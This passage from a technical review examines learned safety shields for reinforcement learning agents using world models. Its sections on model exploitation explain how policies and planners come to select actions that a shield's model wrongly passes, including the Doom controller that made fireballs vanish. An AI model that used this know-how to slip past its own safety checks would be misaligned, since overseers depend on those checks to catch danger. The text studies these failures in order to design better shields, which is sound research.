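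He et al. compared agents with and without the schedule over the first 100 training episodes on the fixed grid, averaging over five trained agents. Both versions began with about the same reward, but the one with the schedule then consistently earned more. The comparison covers only reward, so it doesn't show how many extra violations the unshielded episodes caused, which is the schedule's main drawback. He et al. also don't state whether the plotted reward includes the penalty for interventions. If it does, the penalty alone would lower the score of an agent shielded from the first episode.

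A world model may also represent violations poorly if it never sees one in training. He and colleagues gave three agents the same starting image and the same ten actions, then compared the images that each agent's world model predicted. The model of the agent with the latent shield made the most accurate predictions. One of the other two agents had trained with the exact emulator shield and had never entered an unsafe state, and He and colleagues suggest that this made unsafe states hard for its model to represent. They also suggest that learning to predict violations may have made their own agent's model more accurate about them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

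Pre-training could spare the agent from visiting unsafe states itself, as He and colleagues note. The data can come from existing recordings, simulated failures or human demonstrations.

Training a dynamics model on existing recordings causes no new violations, but recordings of a competent policy contain few violations. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, trained their dynamics model on 1,000 episodes from a fully trained policy. They list the dependence on this data as a limitation and warn that the shield may fail if the data covers extreme dynamics poorly.

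Failures are easy to produce in simulation, so the training data can include many of them. Cao and Bansal scripted 3,000 runs in which a simulated robot arm carries a globe past a vase to a shelf, and 1,286 of them failed. The filter trained on these runs also protected a simulated arm, so the experiment doesn't test whether simulated failures prepare a shield for real ones. If a driving simulator's brakes are stronger than the real vehicle's, the model learns too short a stopping distance, however many simulated crashes it trains on.

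For a task in which a real robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, people operated the arm by remote control and recorded 350 successes and 150 failures. This data is realistic, but collecting 150 real car crashes in the same way would be impractical. People also record only the failures they think of, and the recordings may lack the filter's own recovery manoeuvres, as Cao and Bansal note about their calibration data. The filter's first intervention may therefore take the robot into unfamiliar states.

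### Inferring changed dynamics from recent history

No data set covers every floor, load and tyre that an agent might encounter, so some shields estimate the current dynamics from recent observations.

Kwon and colleagues consider robots whose gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction differ from one episode to the next. Their model, called a function encoder, predicts the next state as a weighted sum

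ŝ′ = b₁ · g₁(s, a) + … + b_k · g_k(s, a).

The functions g₁ to g_k are neural networks that stay fixed after training. The weights b₁ to b_k describe the current dynamics. The robot finds them by a least-squares fit to its recent transitions, which is quick enough to repeat while it moves. The task policy receives the weights as an extra input.

The shield samples several actions from the task policy and gives each one the score

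ν(ŝ′) − 2LΓ.

Here ν is a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and L limits how fast ν can change with the state. The shield keeps adjusting Γ, a bound on the prediction error, so that about 98% of errors fall below it. The factor of 2 allows for errors in the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacles. The shield picks at random among the best actions with a positive score. If no score is positive, it takes the action with the highest score.

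Suppose L is 1, the model predicts that the robot will be 12 cm from an obstacle, and Γ is 5 cm. The score is 2 cm, so the action passes. If the floor is more slippery than expected and recent errors raise Γ to 7 cm, the score drops to −2 cm and the action fails. As the weights adapt to the floor, the errors shrink and the shield allows more actions again.

Kwon and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots with four tasks each. During training, each hidden parameter lay between 0.3 and 1.7. The hardest tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5 and added more obstacles. They combined the shield with a training method that steers the policy away from unsafe actions. Across the tasks, this combination came close to the ideal of high return and few violations, even though it had to infer the hidden parameters, which the six rival methods were given. Some rivals also had few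 violations but earned less reward. The shield checked actions only near obstacles, 7% to 29% of the time, and increased computation time per episode by 5% to 45%. Each result comes from three training runs.

The theorem behind the method is weaker than these results suggest. It limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where δ is the 2% chance that an error exceeds Γ, and ε̄ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether safe actions are available. If one always is, the limit is 2%, or 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If ε̄ is 1, the limit is 100%. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead to keep prediction errors small, so it can't ensure that a safe action will still exist later.

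*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses a longer history, including the agent's earlier episodes in the same environment. An encoder turns this history into a latent state, and all the networks stay fixed after training. For each candidate action, the shield uses the highest of its critics' cost estimates, Q. If Q exceeds the remaining cost budget B, the shield multiplies the action's weight by exp(−(Q − B)). An action whose Q exceeds B by 2 keeps about 14% of its weight. If the other seven of eight sampled candidates are within budget, the shield still picks that action about 2% of the time.

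The researchers chose this soft rule because a strict cut-off is sensitive to errors in the critics, and the two rules performed similarly in most environments. The method's latent transition model only helps shape the latent state during training, and the shield doesn't simulate actions.

The table shows the average cost per episode on 100 test tasks for each environment, with and without the shield. Both agents use the same underlying policy.

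| Environment | What was new | Cost without shield | Cost with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | Goals and obstacles near the edges | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| SafetyPoint | Goals and obstacles near the edges | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| SafetyCar | Goals and obstacles near the edges | 2.95 | 2.37 |
| SafetyAnt | Target speed | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | Target speed | 1.84 | 0.35 |

The figures for SafetyPoint and SafetyCar leave out the first episodes, in which the shielded agent violated the constraints more than the unshielded one. Any agent that learns from history has this weakness, because it needs some experience of a new layout before it can avoid the obstacles there. In SafetyHalfCheetah, the shield cut the return by 39%. The model's prediction error was largest in this environment, which may have made the shield too cautious. None of the tests changes the physics, so they don't show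 how the method would cope with a change such as an icy road.

Cao and Bansal's filter deals with changes in the middle of an episode, such as the slippery zone. It measures the model's current error instead of learning the new dynamics. At each step, the error is the distance between the latent state ẑ that the model predicted and the latent state z that the encoder infers from the new image. Before accepting the next action, the filter searches all latent states within a radius q of the new prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds.

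The radius q is a quantile of past errors. With the settings in the robot experiments, the filter raises the quantile level by 4 percentage points whenever an error exceeds q and lowers it by 1 point otherwise, so in the long run about one error in five exceeds q. The filter also caps q to keep the search close to the prediction, because latent states further away may not correspond to anything real.

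In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered, and the filter steered it away in time. Two other adaptive filters, which don't compare predictions with observations, failed to prevent a crash. In the tomato task, Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed attempts while the filter received images that were ten steps (about two thirds of a second) old. Their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

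On the simulated arm, the filter left more episodes unfinished when the model's errors increased. After the filter intervened in response to a changed environment, the task policy had to continue from positions it had not trained on.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius, but with their settings for the simulated arm, this limit is 47% of steps in a 100-step episode. The proof also assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration recordings, and it doesn't limit violations. The filter can react only after the model has made an error, so it would react too late if the slippery zone began right in front of the obstacle. It also depends on the encoder to detect the change. If the latent state omits the wax's temperature, the prediction and the encoder's result can agree while the wax overheats.

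### When safe and unsafe states share a latent state

A latent shield decides whether to allow an action using only the latent state and the action itself. If two environment states have the same latent state, the shield must make the same decision about a given action in both. When the action is safe in one and unsafe in the other, the shield will either allow it where it is unsafe or block it where it is safe. A better classifier or a longer look-ahead can't fix this, because both work from the same latent state.

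Mootz and colleagues created this situation on purpose by placing a block at a random position in the maze. The block appears in the camera image but not in the readings of the ball's position and velocity. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. A push counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the push or the braking that follows.

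In the latent state of an ordinary world model, the two scenes of a pair were typically more than 80,000 times closer together than unsafe scenes from different pairs. A filter built on this latent state never distinguished between the two scenes of a pair. It blocked both scenes in 484 pairs and passed both in 116.

To measure how common such confusion is, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action. Suppose one cell contains 50 safe actions, a second contains 30 safe and 2 unsafe ones, and a third contains 20 safe and 10 unsafe ones. The overlap is (30 + 20) / 100 = 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and passes none of the 12 unsafe actions has to block the second and third cells, so it blocks at least half of the safe actions. The same reasoning proves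 that the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can block on the recorded data.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. For the ordinary world model, it fell from about 97% to about 85% when the latent states were divided into 200 groups instead of 100, and it would be zero if every recorded action had its own cell. The overlap is useful for comparing latent states with equally fine cells, but it isn't the false-block rate of a real filter, which can treat actions in the same cell differently.

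Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of using the safety labels. The labels can train a classifier on top of a finished world model, help train the world model itself, or train a separate encoder that only the filter uses. The researchers set each filter's threshold to pass about 2% of unsafe actions.

| What the labels train | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions blocked | Unsafe actions passed when the block is the danger | Goals reached |
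|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model | 94–96% | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The separate encoder was best on every measure in the table. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of its episodes ended in a collision, compared with about 7% with the separate encoder. The other two filters had fewer collisions still, mainly because they often stopped the ball before it had moved far.

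The filter on the finished world model passed about 2% of unsafe actions overall, as intended, but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. The overall rate was still low because walls cause many of the collisions, and the ball's position is enough to predict those. Missing information can therefore lead a shield to pass unsafe actions even when it meets its overall target and blocks many safe actions.

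The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of where the labels enter. The separate encoder is a convolutional network, while the other two are transformers, and the architecture may account for part of the difference. Mootz and colleagues also trained the world model with only one weight on the labels, and a higher weight might have preserved the block. All results come from one maze and one type of world model, and the 2% target applies to random pushes rather than to the pushes a planner proposes.

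### Facts that the camera cannot see

A second encoder can recover only information that the sensors recorded, such as the block in the image. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* studies the problem of unrecorded information on a real robot arm and distinguishes two cases.

In an *estimation gap*, the observations don't show whether a violation is happening now. The robot with the pan has to keep the wax below 72°C. A filter with a colour camera and a thermal camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20. The colour-only filter couldn't determine the temperature, and its world model had not learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger. Even when it intervened, its safety policy usually left the pan where it was.

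The researchers then trained a third world model to reconstruct both colour and thermal images from colour images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with the thermal camera. The model had learned from the extra training how lifting affects the temperature, but it still couldn't determine the current temperature from colour images, so the filter couldn't identify the right time to lift.

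A simple classifier labelled 87% of the colour test images correctly, compared with 97% of the thermal ones. Because accuracy makes the gap between the two look small, the researchers also estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety each type of image removes. They found that colour images remove about 22% and thermal images about 80%.

A *prediction gap* occurs when a robot can detect a violation once it happens but can't predict it. For example, a robot tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a world model that used only a camera predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. When the model also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened only once.

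The researchers adjusted the shield's threshold without changing the world models, using the 50 recorded spills and a target of 12% false passes. The camera-only shield then had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, compared with 24% for the shield with the touch sensor. Each shield let the robot spill rice in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only shield blocked 82% of attempts and the shield with the touch sensor blocked 40%.

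## How policies and planners exploit the errors of a shield's model

A shield that passes 2% of unsafe actions in a test may pass a much larger share in use, even if the environment and the sensors stay the same. Most tests draw their actions from recordings or at random, whereas an agent picks actions for their predicted reward. If the model fails to predict the danger of a rewarding action, the agent is led to that action as it searches for reward. Researchers call this model exploitation.

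The argument has three premises:

1. The shield's model produces some false passes.
2. Some of the unsafe actions that pass have a higher predicted reward than the safe ones.
3. The agent searches among the actions that pass, or learns to propose them, and prefers those with the highest predicted reward.

If all three hold, false passes are more common among the actions the agent takes than among those available to it. Sorting candidate actions by predicted reward is enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't intend to evade the shield or know that there is one.

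### From a 2% error to an 87% chance

Almost every learned shield in the experiments so far let some unsafe actions through, so the first premise is well supported. The other two premises determine how much harm a given error rate causes.

Suppose a planner considers 200 candidate actions, of which 100 are safe and 100 unsafe. The shield passes all the safe ones, and each unsafe one has an independent 2% chance of a false pass. The probability that at least one unsafe candidate passes is

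1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

With the same shield, a planner that picks at random from the candidates that pass takes an unsafe action about 2% of the time. A planner that picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward takes an unsafe action 87% of the time if the unsafe actions are shortcuts that all have higher predicted rewards than any safe action. It never takes one if they all have lower predicted rewards.

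Whether unsafe actions bring higher reward depends on the task. In Safety Gym the shortest route often leads through a hazard, while in the Atari games safer play tended to go with higher scores. But a model error can also make an unsafe action appear more rewarding than it is. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze whose learned model lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. If hitting a wall counts as a violation, this error both hides the violation and shortens the predicted route, so the shield wrongly passes the plan and the planner ranks it first.

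The 87% figure also assumes independent errors, which is unrealistic because a network makes similar predictions for similar actions. If the 100 unsafe candidates form ten groups of near-copies, and the shield is right or wrong about each group as a whole, the probability of at least one false pass falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If all 100 form a single group, it falls to 2%.

So correlation makes it less likely that one search finds a false pass. However, in the 2% of situations where the shared error occurs, all 100 unsafe candidates pass, and they pass again whenever the agent returns to that situation. A policy can learn to exploit such an error because reinforcement learning strengthens actions that are repeatedly rewarded. Random sampling errors in the shield average out over training, while exploiting a systematic error is rewarded every time. Independent errors therefore matter mainly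 for a planner that runs a new search at each step, and correlated errors for a policy trained over millions of steps.

### A Doom player that made the fireballs disappear

The best-known case comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom. The player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

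Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. They used these recordings to train a network that compresses each frame into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network that predicts the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this learned model. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of the controller and kept those that survived longest.

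In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some of the simulated games. When a fireball did begin to form, the player moved in a way that made it vanish. These tricks don't exist in the real game. They worked in the simulation because the controller had found inputs for which the network's predictions were wrong.

To make such tricks harder to find, Ha and Schmidhuber varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model samples its next prediction. They trained a controller at each temperature and then tested it over 100 runs of the real game:

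| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures did slightly worse than chance. The model's prediction of death serves the same purpose as a shield's safety head. A shield that ran its rollouts in this model at low temperature would have predicted almost a minute of survival for a controller that died after about five seconds in the real game.

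The top row is weak evidence of exploitation. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters didn't shoot, no matter what the player did, because the model never switched to the kind of future in which fireballs form. Almost any controller would have scored well, without the optimiser having to find an error to exploit. The vanishing fireballs are clearer evidence, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how often they occurred. The scores at the higher temperatures also vary a lot between games, and the best real score has a standard deviation of 556.

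The controller in the experiment could exploit the model more easily because it could read the model's recurrent state. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Such access is still common. In AMBS, for example, the task policy acts on DreamerV3's latent state, which includes the recurrent state.

### Whether the errors are within reach

An agent can exploit only the model errors that occur within the shield's rollouts, which start from the latest real observation and last about 15 steps. A controller that takes 200 simulated steps to steer the model into an impossible state gains nothing against such a shield.

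*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of two policies. For environments with finitely many states and actions, it proves that any model whose ranking of policies differs from the true one contains such a reversal, as long as the set of policies is rich enough. The set of all nearly optimal policies is rich enough. Under these conditions, a model that ranks some unequal policies as equal must also reverse the order of at least one pair. The proof doesn't show that the reversal is large or that training will find it.

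A second theorem in the paper limits the size of the reversals. Let the reward per step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest one-step error, in total variation. A reversal larger than ε means that the model prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. None exists if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1, the most reward a single step can give, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model with a one-step error of 1% is safe to optimise against over 11 steps. With an error of 0.15%, the limit AMBS would need for its guarantee, the horizon is about 27 steps. Making a model 100 times more accurate extends the horizon only about tenfold.

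This supports the practice of training policies on short rollouts that branch off from real states, which Janner and colleagues popularised in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). With only a few simulated steps, the policy has little opportunity to exploit the model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) provides some evidence that this works. Its planner optimises actions directly in a latent world model, yet the predicted and actual returns differed little on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. The paper suggests that this is due to the short horizon and replanning at every step. The result covers only one task, with 30 test episodes, and measures reward rather than safety.

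But a short horizon also allows actions that cause harm beyond it, and a policy that gains from such actions will learn them even if the shield's model is perfect. A recoverability test blocks these actions, but it depends on the backup policy, which can also be exploited.

### One oily corridor and five designs

How strongly an optimiser selects for false passes depends on how it is connected to the shield. For example, a warehouse robot can reach its goal by a long route worth 6 points, or through a short corridor with oil on the floor, worth 10 points before any penalty for skidding. The robot skids in 30% of crossings, and each skid deducts 20 points, so the corridor is worth 10 − 0.3 · 20 = 4 points on average. The shield's model correctly predicts skids in most of the corridor, but it predicts a dry floor in a strip along the left wall that no recording covers.

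Training a task policy without the shield does not favour the shield's errors. If engineers train the policy in the real warehouse, count skids against it, and add the shield afterwards, it takes the long way. If they train it only to reach the goal, it heads down the corridor, but it uses the strip only if its usual path happens to lie there.

**A task policy penalised for overrides.** Now the shield is active during training, and each override deducts 5 points. This removes the advantage of using the middle of the corridor, but not that of using the strip. If training penalises only overrides, the strip is worth 10 points and the policy learns to hug the left wall. If it also penalises real skids, as latent shielding does with violations, the strip is worth 4 points and the policy goes the long way round. Penalising real violations therefore counteracts the incentive to evade the shield,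 but only if the total penalty is high enough. If only 10% of crossings ended in a skid, the strip would be worth 8 points and the policy would use it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained policies for a simulated game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field, and it loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter against an opponent that tries to cause failures. They then trained the task policies with this filter on, without adding a penalty for overrides, and kept the same filter in use afterwards. The policies had a higher win rate than eight other safe reinforcement learning methods.

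Wu and colleagues prove that training behind a perfect filter doesn't weaken a policy against opponents who also play safely. A perfect filter never lets a dangerous move through, so the proof doesn't cover policies that exploit a filter's errors. In the paper, "exploitability" means a policy's weakness against a clever opponent. The rule that a fall loses the game protects their design when the filter is wrong, because a policy that learned to get dangerous moves past the filter would lose games as a result during training.

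*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows another drawback of training behind a shield. In a two-player version of Snake, agents trained with a shield were worse at avoiding violations on their own than agents trained without one, even when they had lost 100 points for each blocked action. An agent that relies on its shield proposes more unsafe actions, and the shield may wrongly pass any of them. If it passes 2% of unsafe proposals, an agent that makes five per episode will get at least one through in about 10% of episodes, and an agent that makes 50 will do so in about 64%.

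A task policy can learn to exploit the errors of the shield's model if it is trained in that same model. In the model, a robot never skids on the strip along the left wall, so crossing there earns the full 10 points. The policy learns to use the strip even if the shield never intervenes or sends any other signal during training. When the robot later proposes the strip in the real warehouse, the shield uses the same model, predicts no skid, and allows the crossing.

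A planner that searches only the branches that pass the check needs no training. Every crossing through the middle fails the check, so if any candidate runs along the wall, it becomes the best one left. The order of planning and checking matters a lot. The planner in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues samples 300 plans, chooses one, and only then submits an action to the filter, so the filter's errors don't influence the search. The planner in dynamic model predictive shielding applies the recoverability test to every step of every plan.

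Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, studied a related method, in which a robot samples several action sequences and executes the one with the best predicted outcome. On a real robot arm, the success rate was 35% when the robot scored sequences by the model's ordinary predictions and 70% when it scored each by its worst plausible outcome. The difference shows that ordinary predictions overrate some candidates, but it doesn't separate the effect of searching from the effect of averaging over good and bad outcomes.

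A wide search doesn't always find an unsafe action that the shield passes, as the parking trials in *JEPA-Shield* showed. If the shield's margin for prediction errors covers the largest error the search can reach, a policy or planner can't exploit the model's errors.

A backup policy trained to minimise predicted cost can also exploit the model's errors, even though it ignores reward. Suppose the robot is already sliding and has ten possible manoeuvres, none of which can prevent a crash. If the model has an independent 2% chance of wrongly predicting success for each, there is an 18% chance that it does so for at least one. The safety Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions, so it uses the false prediction. The state then counts as recoverable, and so does every earlier state from which the robot can reach it. One such error can therefore lead the shield to approve unsafe actions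 many steps before the crash. The backup policy's own actions are not checked either, because the shield has nothing else to fall back on.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated car, whose world model was trained without examples of the car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model simulated the car driving in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside the area, so driving in looked harmless.

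Seo and colleagues then measured the effect on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter and in 30% with a latent filter trained entirely in the world model. The filter rated unfamiliar actions as safer than they were and sometimes proposed unsafe actions itself. The world model's average error was about the same with the filter as without it (60.2 against 59.3), so the filter did not keep the arm in situations that the model predicted more accurately. A version that also treated uncertain predictions as failures reduced the failure rate to 20% but left 8% of runs unfinished instead of 1%. They had not trained the task policy against either filter, so any selection for model errors came from training the filter.

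### One model, one set of blind spots

Designers often use the same world model for training and shielding because training a good one takes a lot of resources. In AMBS, as Goodall and Belardinelli describe it, a single DreamerV3 model generates the rollouts used to train the task and backup policies and the rollouts the shield uses to check them. Because all three components rely on this model, if it wrongly predicts a dry floor along the left wall, the task policy proposes crossing that strip, the shield approves it, and the backup policy has never practised recovering from a skid there.

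Suppose the policy's model and the shield's model each miss the danger in 5% of hazardous situations. If they are the same model, both miss the same 5%. If they are separate models with independent errors, both miss the danger in only 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.25% of hazardous situations. If each model misses half of the situations that the other misses, both miss the danger in 2.5%.

A shield that shares the policy's model can still stop the many violations that happen when the policy takes an action that the model correctly predicts is dangerous. This is probably why AMBS reduced violations so much in some Atari games. The remaining violations should then come disproportionately from the model's errors.

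Mootz and colleagues' experiment, in which the planner's latent state lacked the block, fits this pattern. Without a filter, 37% of episodes ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% with it touching the block. A filter that used the same latent state cut wall contacts, which that state could represent, to 1% of episodes. It cut block contacts by only about three quarters, to 3%, and may have done so mostly by stopping the ball early.

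### Separate models, retraining and smaller searches

The obvious remedy is to train a separate model for the shield. In the maze, the filter with its own encoder reduced block contacts to 1% of episodes, but wall contacts rose to 6%. The filter's 2% limit on false passes applies only to random pushes, and Mootz and colleagues leave its extension to a planner's proposals for future work. The planner may not have exploited the filter, because a 2% false-pass rate could produce about as many contacts if an episode contained three or four unsafe proposals.

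Separation helps less when the two models still share training data or sensors. Two networks trained on the same recordings will both lack data about the strip along the left wall. Training them on different recordings would help with that gap, but not if the missing information is how hot the wax in a pan is and both models use a colour camera, which doesn't measure temperature. Separation also doesn't protect against a planner that submits many candidates to the shield, because such a planner selects for the shield's errors whether or not it shares them.

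Retraining on real failures corrects the model's errors directly. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose repeating three steps: the controller acts in the real environment, the model learns from the results, and the controller trains in the improved model. AMBS similarly keeps training its model on the shielded agent's experience. Exploitation makes this more efficient because it leads the agent to the errors that most affect its behaviour. But each correction may require a real violation, and the agent can find another error in the next round of training.

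Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to repair a model without relying on real failures. Their method shows a person two simulated rollouts and asks which is more realistic, then adjusts the model to make that one more likely. The wording matters because someone asked which rollout is better might choose one that passes through a wall. The method concentrates on situations where the model is uncertain.

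In the experiments, a program that knew the true dynamics replaced the person. With 1,600 comparisons, the share of correct predictions in 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. In a maze with 400 combinations of cell and action, 97.2% accuracy would leave about 11 wrong predictions, and a policy may need only one that wrongly allows passage through a wall to exploit the model. The experiments measured prediction errors but didn't test whether policies stopped exploiting them.

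The planner can also submit fewer candidates. With 100 unsafe candidates, the probability of at least one false pass is 87%. It falls to 18% with ten and 2% with one. But the planner may then miss good safe actions, and the backup policy has to step in more often. The limit should count every attempt at a decision, because a software agent that revises a rejected action until something passes is also searching. Limiting candidates does little about a trained policy, which may submit a single action that millions of training steps have already selected.

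Finally, designers can keep the shield's decisions out of the policy's training. This removes the incentive to turn blocked actions into similar ones that pass, but it brings back the conflict that Goodall and Belardinelli saw in Safety Gym, where the task policy keeps proposing the blocked route. If the policy trains in the shield's model, withholding the decisions doesn't stop it from exploiting the model's errors, since the warehouse robot learns to use the strip without them. Counting real skids removes the strip's advantage either way, but the robot has to skid before the training can count them.

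## Shields that estimate their own uncertainty

In the warehouse example, the shield approved the strip along the left wall because its model predicted a dry floor there, even though no recording covered the strip. If the model had also estimated its uncertainty about the strip, the shield could have used that estimate to block it. Researchers call uncertainty due to lack of data epistemic uncertainty. More recordings reduce it, but not the randomness of the environment itself, such as whether a tyre slips on a wet patch.

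Shields that use such estimates share a rule: they accept an action only if it is safe under every model, or every outcome, that is still plausible given the data. If M is the set of plausible models and S(m, a) is the safety margin that model m predicts for action a, the shield accepts a if

min over m in M of S(m, a) ≥ 0.

A shield that assumes the weakest plausible brakes prevents a crash if the true braking strength lies within the plausible range. A wider range is more likely to include the true value, but it also makes the shield block more safe actions.

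### Error bars from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process predicts a bell curve instead of a single number. The curve is narrow near the training data and wide far from it. Its variance at a new input x* is

k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*.

Here k measures how similar two inputs are, k* contains the similarities between x* and the training inputs, K contains the similarities among the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the noise variance. Suppose there is one training input, σ² is 0.01, and two inputs at distance d have similarity exp(−d²/2). The standard deviation is then 0.1 at the training input, 0.8 at distance 1, and 1.0 at distance 3, where the training input has almost no effect on the uncertainty.

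Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, build these error bars into the recoverability test from model predictive shielding:

1. The shield represents the current state as a small ellipsoid that allows for sensor noise.
2. It simulates the proposed action for one step and the backup policy after that, for N steps in all. At each step the ellipsoid moves and changes size, to reflect both the model's uncertainty and the uncertainty about the previous state.
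3. It accepts the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

Each ellipsoid extends z standard deviations from its centre, where z depends on the tolerated risk per check. A risk of 1 in 10,000 gives a z of about 3.7, and 1 in a million gives about 4.8. The stricter check takes no more computation. A shield that counted violations in simulated runs would need about 46,000 runs per check to verify a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence.

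The proof adds up the risks of all checks. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per check, an episode of 200 steps is safe with probability at least 98%. (The paper gives the tolerance in its main experiments as 1 in 100,000, but the bounds it lists match 1 in 10,000.) For the proof to hold, the designer must supply a linear backup policy and an invariant set in which that policy works. The model's errors must also stay in proportion to its predicted uncertainty, and its predictions must stay Gaussian over many steps.

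The proof has a gap because each ellipsoid limits the risk of breaking one constraint at one step, but a successful recovery must satisfy every constraint at every step. With 100 steps and ten constraints, the total risk could be up to 1,000 times the tolerance. Dividing the tolerance by 1,000 closes the gap and makes the ellipsoids only about 40% wider, as long as the bell-curve assumption holds that far from the centre.

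Goodall and Belardinelli tested that assumption by drawing 5,000 samples at each step and comparing them with a bell curve. Samples from the balancing-cart task mostly passed. In the simplest obstacle task, the samples failed at 13 of 21 steps, although the deviations were small. The test provides little evidence about the extremes on which the guarantee depends, because an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would occur on average only 0.5 times in 5,000 samples.

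The experiments covered ten simulated environments with five training runs each. By the end of training, the shielded agents had a measured safety probability of 1 in all ten, but they violated constraints early on, before the model was well calibrated. The loss in performance varied. On a task where a cart must move at a target speed, the shielded agent's return was 30.7. Dynamic model predictive shielding, which had the exact dynamics and no noise, reached 65.1, and an unshielded agent trained with a safety constraint reached 152 and was safe 98% of the time.

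In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the shield overrode the task policy at every step. The robot collected the full reward for not falling but never hopped. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the small region in which the linear backup policy provably works. That policy and its invariant set came from the simulator's dynamics, so the method relies on some prior knowledge of the environment here.

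### Ensembles of neural networks

Gaussian processes take a lot of computation beyond about 20 state variables, while a world model's latent state can have hundreds. For larger problems, researchers often use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Training brings their predictions closer together where data is plentiful, but the predictions can differ elsewhere, so disagreement suggests that data is missing.

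Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, use a shield that accepts a plan only if every network in an ensemble predicts that it is safe. Each network predicts the next state and an ellipsoid of uncertainty around it, so a plan produces one tube of possible states per network. All the tubes must stay within the constraints and end in a known safe region. Among the plans that meet these conditions, the shield picks the one whose first action v₀ is closest to the agent's proposed action u, by minimising ‖u − v₀‖². The agent therefore gets a corrected version of its action instead of an emergency stop. If even one network predicts a violation for every plan, the shield finds no solution and continues with the plan from the previous step.

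The tubes can quickly become too wide to fit between obstacles, because uncertainty compounds from step to step as prediction errors do. Gronauer and colleagues slow this growth by assuming that the robot will steer back towards the planned path. If each step adds 1 cm of uncertainty and the corrections lower the growth factor from 1.1 to 0.8, the tube extends less than 5 cm to each side after 15 steps, instead of 32 cm.

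The method had significantly fewer violations than other safe reinforcement learning algorithms, but it reached zero only when the researchers added a rough model of the dynamics. It also needs a safe controller to collect the first training data, though that controller can be poor at the task. The researchers do not prove that the real system stays within one of the ensemble's tubes.

UNISafe, the latent safety filter by Seo and colleagues, treats disagreement itself as a failure. The researchers first train a world model, and then a separate ensemble that predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each member outputs a bell curve. The filter measures disagreement as

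u = H(average of the members' curves) − average of H(each member's curve),

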